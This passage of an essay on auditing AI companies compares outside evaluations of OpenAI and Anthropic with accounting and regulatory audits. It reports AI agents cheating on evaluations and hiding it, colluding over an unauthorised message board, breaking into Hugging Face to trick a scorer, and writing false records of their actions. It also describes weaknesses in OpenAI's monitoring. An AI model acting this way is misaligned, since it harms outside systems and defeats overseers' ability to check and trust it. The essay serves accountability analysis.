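METR published all its estimates and said that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to distrusting a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. METR could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, which came from the usual method. That would have been easier to explain, and most readers would have accepted it, but METR refused to give comfort that its evidence did not support.

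METR still offered some comfort by concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls "Critical". It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under examination. These are reasonable grounds for a judgement, but weaker than a successful test of METR's own.

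Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model did not even reach "High", the level below "Critical". METR's report did not say this, so anyone who read it as confirming OpenAI's claim took more comfort from it than METR had offered.

METR focused on what the model could do rather than whether it would behave well. But METR did notice cheating, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had hidden its misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

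METR finds bad behaviour reassuring and good behaviour alarming, which can sound as if no evidence could count against its view. It is right to worry about good behaviour, because fewer reported problems may only mean a lower detection rate. Its reassurance is less convincing, because a shop that catches many clumsy thieves has learned little about how many careful ones it misses. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation, but this doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result. METR says that tests before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

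METR also warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the company's review.

### Audits that a bad organisation would fail

Asking whether an organisation with a serious problem would have received a different report is more helpful than distinguishing paperwork from real work. That distinction explains the Facebook assessments well, but it doesn't explain why the tests of DNA software were so uninformative, or why METR's report was more useful than its measurements. Facebook could let developers collect the data of users' friends and still pass, because its own criteria did not rule that out. The tests of DNA software had no failing mark, so the software could hardly fail. The Comptroller's review embarrassed the city's department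 because the staff repeated the department's work on the same companies and counted what the department had missed.

Such checks aren't always expensive. Gray quotes a security expert who says that a superficial assessor confirms that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a proper auditor tries to set a weak one. Trying this takes a few minutes and would expose a company that had written the policy but never applied it.

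The standard also has to be hard for the auditee to adjust. If a company can choose its own criteria, it will tend to choose ones it already meets. If the government sets a single test for everyone, companies may learn to pass that test without solving the underlying problem. For example, a hiring software vendor could equalise the share of each group that scores above the median and leave the top scores as unequal as before. A sensible compromise is for someone other than the auditee to set the criteria before the audit, and for the auditor to choose the samples or tasks without announcing them.

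The FTC moved in this direction after Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC said the assessor must now gather its own facts and do its own sampling and testing, rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor. Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) reports that the FTC's chairman told a legislator the agency had effectively removed "insufficiently rigorous" assessors by not approving them again.

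The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) carried out the first assessment under the new order. It found that the main elements of an effective privacy programme were in place but some were incomplete, and it reported gaps and weaknesses, including a need for stronger independent oversight of privacy within the company. Under the old order, PwC had found Facebook's controls effective three times. The stricter standard probably contributed to the different result, but Facebook had also received a very large fine and had a new assessor and a new privacy programme, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the standard. Users could not learn what the specific gaps were, because Facebook and the FTC removed them from the documents released to MLex.

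## What the auditor may see and publish

The redactions in Protiviti's assessment kept Facebook's users from knowing whether a gap was a missing signature or a fault that exposed millions of accounts. Readers of AI audits often can't judge how serious a gap is either, because the auditor and the company have agreed beforehand on what the auditor may see and publish.

An auditor's access limits what it can find, and its right to publish determines whether readers can judge how thoroughly it looked. In the restaurant chain, an auditor who has opened every fridge and one who has only read head office's policy can both write that they found no serious problem. Readers can tell the two reports apart only if they know what each auditor asked for, what the chain refused to show, and what it cut from the report. If the chain can also cut those details, it can present the quick audit as a thorough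 one.

According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Developers have also restricted publication. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the public post, as METR disclosed at the top of it. Legal review may protect trade secrets, but communications staff are employed to protect the company's image.

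Later that year, outsiders got much further inside OpenAI and Anthropic, under three arrangements with very different terms.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

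The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its safeguards in production, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. When the findings came out on 22 October, the independent evidence was therefore at least three months old, and readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the current system.

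OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organizations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, they explained that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

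On these terms the pilot was closer to private advice than to an audit. The advice was probably very good, since OpenAI could repair faults that its own staff had missed. The vulnerabilities in the summary are fairly credible, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to let the researchers invent any. A summary that reported none would have deserved much less trust, because readers could not have known whether OpenAI had removed some.

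METR had already done something similar at Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) described how David Rein, a staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. The detailed report stayed private there too, but METR wrote publicly that none of the vulnerabilities he found severely undermined the main claims in a risk report Anthropic had published. Readers could use that statement without knowing what the vulnerabilities were, because it connects the private findings to a public claim.

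### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps a company build better AI much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can't easily measure this speedup from the models a company releases.

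METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. On his blog, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account of what they saw. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power and efficiency of its model training, staff numbers and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of subjects fixed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for the study and commented on the analysis. METR would have struggled to interpret the data without them, but their involvement meant that the auditee was helping to assemble the evidence.

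METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most precise evidence it could publish was an index combining many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and thought Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the estimate.

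METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions about risk. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It disclosed both, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

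In its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR's uncertainty is a good reason not to assume that the hidden evidence is decisive.

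Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

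His argument is stronger than most appeals to trade secrecy, because publishing the evidence for this danger could increase it. But a company would also want to withhold that evidence for commercial reasons, so a reader who cannot see the redacted pages cannot tell how many of the cuts Anthropic would have made if it had no competitors.

### Six METR researchers with Anthropic laptops

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see more than this, and for longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September 2026, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR researchers had started work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the announcement at length. The researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees can tell them what they would tell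 a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

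These are the most generous terms of the three:

| | OpenAI pilot | Study of research speed at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | METR staff | Six METR researchers |
| To what | Code, documents and some technical staff, for one monitoring system | Internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews, on one question | Tools and information similar to those of internal risk teams |
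| For how long | Three weeks | About 11 weeks | Since October 2026 |
| What the company could redact | Sensitive information | Anything non-public, but not the overall conclusions | Narrow categories defined in advance |
| Could evaluators disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | Yes, and they could dispute them |

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to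 redactions that they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar rights to publish and also get access like an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme.

Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that several outside organisations evaluate it, although one of them needs Anthropic's permission to report its findings. Readers need to know an evaluator's tier as well as its name. A clean report from the lowest tier deserves the least trust, because Anthropic could have blocked a bad one.

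Anthropic does not seem to have offered these terms at first. Reuters, carried by NDTV, found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as they went on. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

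### What employees may tell an evaluator

Documents rarely record everything that is wrong at a company. An engineer may know that her team ignores a certain alarm, or that a reassuring test left out the hardest cases, and an evaluator may have to talk to her to find out. Whether she talks depends on what she thinks will happen to her afterwards.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked this to their contact with evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni, who wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him because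 of how he communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated how the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and he said talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for that. It would not give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

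Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the researchers did pass on secrets without permission, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them, and evaluators would suffer too if companies came to think they leaked secrets. If the researchers didn't, OpenAI punished people for helping an audit. Their former colleagues may not know either, and cautious employees who don't know will say less to the next evaluator. The three researchers warned of this chilling effect, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

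Six weeks later, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors. They come from METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The terms fell well short of that:

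- *Apollo* has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports.
- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope.
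- *Transluce* has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- *Goodfire* will help to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls these worthwhile projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

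Apollo's rules for conversations are the most detailed. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

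The last rule is partly reasonable, because auditors should not publish gossip as fact and an engineer may be wrong about another team's work. But asking OpenAI to confirm that a team ignores its alarms may reveal who mentioned them. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, which might have supported the engineer's story without their having to ask anyone. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that conversations with employees matter because they show evaluators their blind spots.

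OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. It has a fair point that four assessments are more than most AI companies have allowed. Still, an auditor who needs the auditee's permission to interview a witness is less likely to hear about what the auditee most wants to hide.

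### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some of an audit private. If a detailed account of how to get round a monitoring system were published before the company had fixed the weakness, it would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, including AI agents that can search the web. Even after the company has fixed it, other companies may have the same weakness.

Trade secrets are a harder case. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Many evaluators work with several developers, which makes leaks more damaging. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, this is why Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR's embedded team. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic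 on other projects can't see the embedded team's work either.

Secrecy can also lead to better audits. A company will show an evaluator more if it trusts the evaluator to keep the information confidential, and an auditor who saw everything and published half of it might be more useful than one who could publish everything but saw very little. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with information on unreleased models at the most restricted end, where only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. Even so, METR's *Updates* acknowledges that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but the news would still worry a company that had just handed over its training records.

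The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A list of the methods that made a model improve so quickly would interest competitors, but an outsider would also need it to judge whether the improvement will continue. A company can honestly call almost any important fact about its models commercially sensitive, so a general right to redact such facts could let it redact most of what an audit finds, even if nobody at the company intends to hide anything.

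### Settling disputes over redactions

METR has separated control over evidence from control over conclusions. Four developers let METR examine their internal use of AI agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they "had no editorial control", according to METR's summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The public report opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

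METR's distinction is useful, but removing evidence can weaken a conclusion even if its wording stays the same. For example, "The company's controls have serious gaps" is alarming when followed by three examples, but readers can easily ignore it once those examples are removed.

The companies have accepted some limits on their power to redact. Anthropic's redaction categories for METR's embedded team are fixed in advance, so it can't add a new one after reading an embarrassing draft. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. These limits will restrain a company that cares about its reputation. But each company is a party to any dispute over its redactions, and if it rejects the evaluator's objections, the evaluator's main remedy is to complain publicly. An evaluator that complains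 too often may worry about its next contract or invitation.

Someone outside the dispute could read the full report. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners publish little of what they see, but they work for a public authority that the bank did not choose and that can order changes, a power METR lacks even though it can publish. After BCCI collapsed, Britain required auditors to report serious findings to the regulator, which let the authorities learn of a problem without alarming depositors. Mowshowitz similarly urges Congress to subpoena the unredacted study of Anthropic. Legislators could then check whether the redactions were reasonable, but they would need expert help, and large committees tend to leak secrets.

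### Reading a redacted report

A redaction could mean that a company is hiding a problem or only protecting a product. An invented example shows how much it helps to let auditors say that something important is missing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a serious problem, and auditors find 160 of these problems and raise no false alarms. In half of those cases, the company gets the finding removed from the published report. Among all the other companies, 10% remove important material for honest commercial reasons.

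| What the auditors may disclose | What the reader sees | Reports | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about redactions | No problem reported | 920 | 13% |
| Whether important material is missing | No problem reported, nothing important missing | 756 | 5% |
| Whether important material is missing | No problem reported, important material missing | 164 | 51% |

The auditors do the same work in every row. If they can't mention redactions, all 920 reports look alike, and each should reassure a reader only mildly. If they can, most readers get a much more reliable clean report, and the rest know to ask questions.

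The benefit disappears if honest companies redact too much. If every company removed important material, all 920 reports would carry the warning and the chance of a problem would be 13% again. Honest companies therefore have a reason to redact narrowly, since heavy redactions make them look like companies with something to hide.

METR's study of Anthropic carries such a warning, but unlike in the example, Anthropic could not remove the conclusion. Readers can take it as the opinion of people who saw a great deal and were free to say what they thought. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large speedup, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds, which makes them more credible. The doubling could embarrass a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but it might also impress investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Its publication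 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would tolerate a purely damaging finding. METR's public review of Anthropic's February risk report is better evidence, because METR (2026) found that a section of the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Some parts of the study also deserve more trust than others. The 1.9 figure comes with a stated method and an interval. METR also reported that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. METR says its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its assessment. A reader who can't see any of that information has reason to be even less confident.

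The OpenAI pilot supports the narrower conclusion that the company's monitoring had real weaknesses in July 2026, but it provides no independent evidence that OpenAI has fixed them. Readers also can't infer from the lack of complaints about redactions that OpenAI made few, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose them. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is free to object to redactions, so if it publishes a report without objecting, readers will have some reason to think the redactions were fair.

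## What follows when an audit finds or misses a problem

METR can complain in public about Anthropic's redactions, and it told OpenAI about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but it can't make either company fix anything. Most auditors are in the same position. A finding changes conduct only if somebody else, such as a board, a regulator or a customer, is able and willing to act on it. Auditors also need a reason to look for problems, and what happens to them after they miss one affects how hard they look for the next.

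### More inspections in Gujarat

Gujarat's pollution board had its own inspectors, who visited many plants less often than the rules prescribed. Officials normally used their own judgement about which plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), the economists who reformed the state's private audits, report an experiment with 960 plants. They doubled the rate of inspection for a group chosen at random rather than by officials.

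The board cited plants for violations more than twice as often if they received extra inspections. Yet the plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others, and any fall in their average pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The board was also no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, because the extra visits found few extreme polluters.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, uses records of 10,000 dealings between plants and the board to estimate what regulation cost the plants. Most of the cost fell on extreme polluters. The average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group, where officials had chosen most of their targets.

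A hypothetical example shows why more inspections might achieve so little. Suppose cleaning up would cost a plant 300,000 rupees a year and a closure order would cost it 2 million. If the plant is only slightly over the limit, perhaps 5% of inspections lead to closure, so one inspection a year has an expected cost of 100,000 rupees. A second inspection raises this to about 200,000, which is still less than the cost of cleaning up. If half of all inspections led to closure, one inspection a year would have an expected cost of 1 million rupees, and cleaning up would be cheaper.

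The board had some excuse for leniency. Its main penalties were closing a plant and cutting off its water or power, which are very harsh for a small violation. A regulator that could also impose moderate fines might have achieved more with the extra inspections.

Assigning auditors at random stops plants from choosing lenient ones, but inspecting plants at random ignores what inspectors already know about where the worst pollution is. In the economists' model, inspections of plants the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The economists also found that the board had poor information about pollution, so truthful audits could have helped it choose better targets.

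Detection can change behavior without legal penalties, as it did in Java when officials expected auditors to read out their findings at a village meeting. Gujarat's plants faced no such meeting, and people living nearby could not easily find out which plants had broken the pollution limits.

### Three auditors after a failure

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. As regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The fine was only $500,000, but the conviction barred Andersen from auditing companies listed in the United States, and clients had already been leaving for months.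 Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, soon closed almost entirely. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

Andersen's punishment was enormous, but the criminal case was about destroying evidence rather than poor auditing. A partner at another firm could have concluded that the most important lesson was to preserve documents.

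EY survived a comparable failure. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. EY had given it clean reports for years, while Financial Times journalists published evidence of fraud and the German financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. A special investigation by KPMG, another accounting firm, could not verify much of Wirecard's business, and EY then refused to sign the 2019 accounts. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, fined five of its auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other organisations of public interest. EY kept its existing clients, though some chose to leave, and Wirecard's administrator and many investors sued it for far more than the fine.

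The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. One of its auditors was Prager Metis, a much smaller firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, accused Prager Metis of falsely claiming that its FTX audits followed professional standards and of not properly considering whether it had the competence to do the work. Prager Metis settled in 2024 for $745,000, roughly one cent for every $100 missing, without admitting or denying the charges. It also accepted limits on new clients and agreed to hire a consultant to review its auditing.

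In these cases, the size of the official fine was a poor guide to how much the failure harmed the auditor. Andersen and EY received fines of almost the same size, but only EY still exists. Lost clients, court cases and restrictions on future work did much more harm. A firm deciding how many hours to spend checking a doubtful bank balance can't easily predict any of these, and the partners who decided to spend fewer hours may have retired before anyone discovers the fraud.

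Andersen's collapse also made severe punishment less likely for the remaining firms. It left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies, and losing another would leave some clients with almost no choice of auditor. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, American prosecutors accepted a $456 million settlement instead of seeking a conviction. Frontier AI has even fewer qualified evaluators, so a government might hesitate to withdraw an evaluator's licence even after a serious mistake.

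### Inspecting the audit firms

Before Enron, large American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and concluded that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards. The review became public in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Later that year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. It can fine firms and bar them from auditing listed companies. Audit firms can't choose their inspector, and they can't withhold its funding because companies and brokers are required to pay the fees that cover its costs.

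The inspectors choose some completed audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They record a serious deficiency if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

| Inspection year | All firms inspected | Big Four firms in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Even in the better year, one in five of the Big Four audits that the inspectors examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily false, since an auditor can skip a necessary test and still reach the right opinion. The PCAOB also picks many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so ordinary audits probably have this problem less often.

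The improvement in the PCAOB's inspection results is hard to interpret. Auditors may have worked harder, or inspectors may have become more lenient or picked easier audits. Nobody repeats a random sample of the PCAOB's inspections, so outsiders can't measure how many deficiencies it misses.

Firms also have a reason to prepare for the inspections instead of doing better audits. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB staff it had hired. It then improved the working papers for some of those audits after issuing its reports. This cheating would have lowered any deficiency rate that included those inspections. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

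Better evidence comes from a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux of foreign auditors of US-listed companies. He compared auditors based in countries where the PCAOB could inspect them with auditors based in countries that refused inspections, including China at the time. Auditors who could face inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began. The countries that refused differed in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain if inspection had no effect.

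Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, which on its own could be evidence of comfort instead of better auditing. Lamoreaux's results concern what auditors and their clients did, and the two studies together make a reasonably good case that inspection improved audits. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and neither study measured a detection rate.

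### Whether failure only brings more audit

Power would have expected much of what followed Enron. Congress made auditors check large companies' internal controls as well as their accounts, and created a public body to check the auditors. One of the largest accounting firms closed, but the profession as a whole got much more work.

But the Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers. Chief executives had to certify the accounts personally, and could go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. In response to Wirecard, Germany removed the head of its financial regulator, gave the regulator new investigative powers, and greatly raised the limits on what auditors must pay for negligence. Power's critics could fairly count these changes to people's incentives as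 learning from failure.

Legislators have sometimes cut auditing back as well. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from outside checks of their controls, mainly because of the cost. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate did not pass the proposal. Auditors can also withdraw. Weeks after FTX collapsed, the accounting firm Mazars stopped checking the reserves of cryptocurrency exchanges, even though customers were especially keen to know whether the exchanges held their money.

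Power is therefore right that failure usually leads to more auditing, but his claim is too strong if it means that failure leads to nothing else. It also leaves open whether the extra auditing is any good. When inspections by a public body replaced friendly reviews between competitors, auditing increased, and the evidence suggests that the inspections were better than the reviews.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

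OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face, not an auditor, discovered the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the attack. Hugging Face reported it to the police and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

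OpenAI could have found out about the break-in much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after a separate alert the day before.

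METR had looked at OpenAI during those weeks, and in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol it took some reassurance from OpenAI's record of catching misbehaviour. OpenAI noticed several times what these agents were doing, but its staff did not recognise how serious the problem was or pass the warnings to the people who needed them. The model mainly responsible was also a different one, which OpenAI used only internally. METR had stated its conclusions cautiously, but this was still a miss for anyone who took its report as reassurance about the whole company.

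After the break-in, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and let them talk to staff. According to Greenblatt's summary, published under the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

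Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but carried out the attack in case the scorer rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI found that its own version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Village officials in Java became more honest when they faced a strict check, whereas the prospect of one led these agents to put more effort into hiding their cheating.

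The investigators also found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The examples they saw were easy-to-notice tests, and they found no sign that agents had altered the original transcripts for that week. They concluded that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, an auditor of an AI company has to worry that the system under examination may try to rewrite the evidence without any human asking it to, a problem accountants mostly don't have.

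METR took no payment for the investigation, and OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. The main limit was the scope, which OpenAI and the investigators agreed beforehand. The investigators examined why the agents behaved as they did, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, the extent of the damage, how well the company had investigated itself or whether its planned repairs would work. They also could not check OpenAI's report, because they did not see it before publication. The public therefore got independent evidence about the agents' motives but had to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn why nobody stopped them.

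The failure changed OpenAI's conduct. The company locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed its most advanced training runs, restricted its agents' internet access and put more computing power into monitoring their reasoning. Axios also reports that the company delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. OpenAI's measures went well beyond hiring another auditor, though its reputation and the safety of its products also depended on them.

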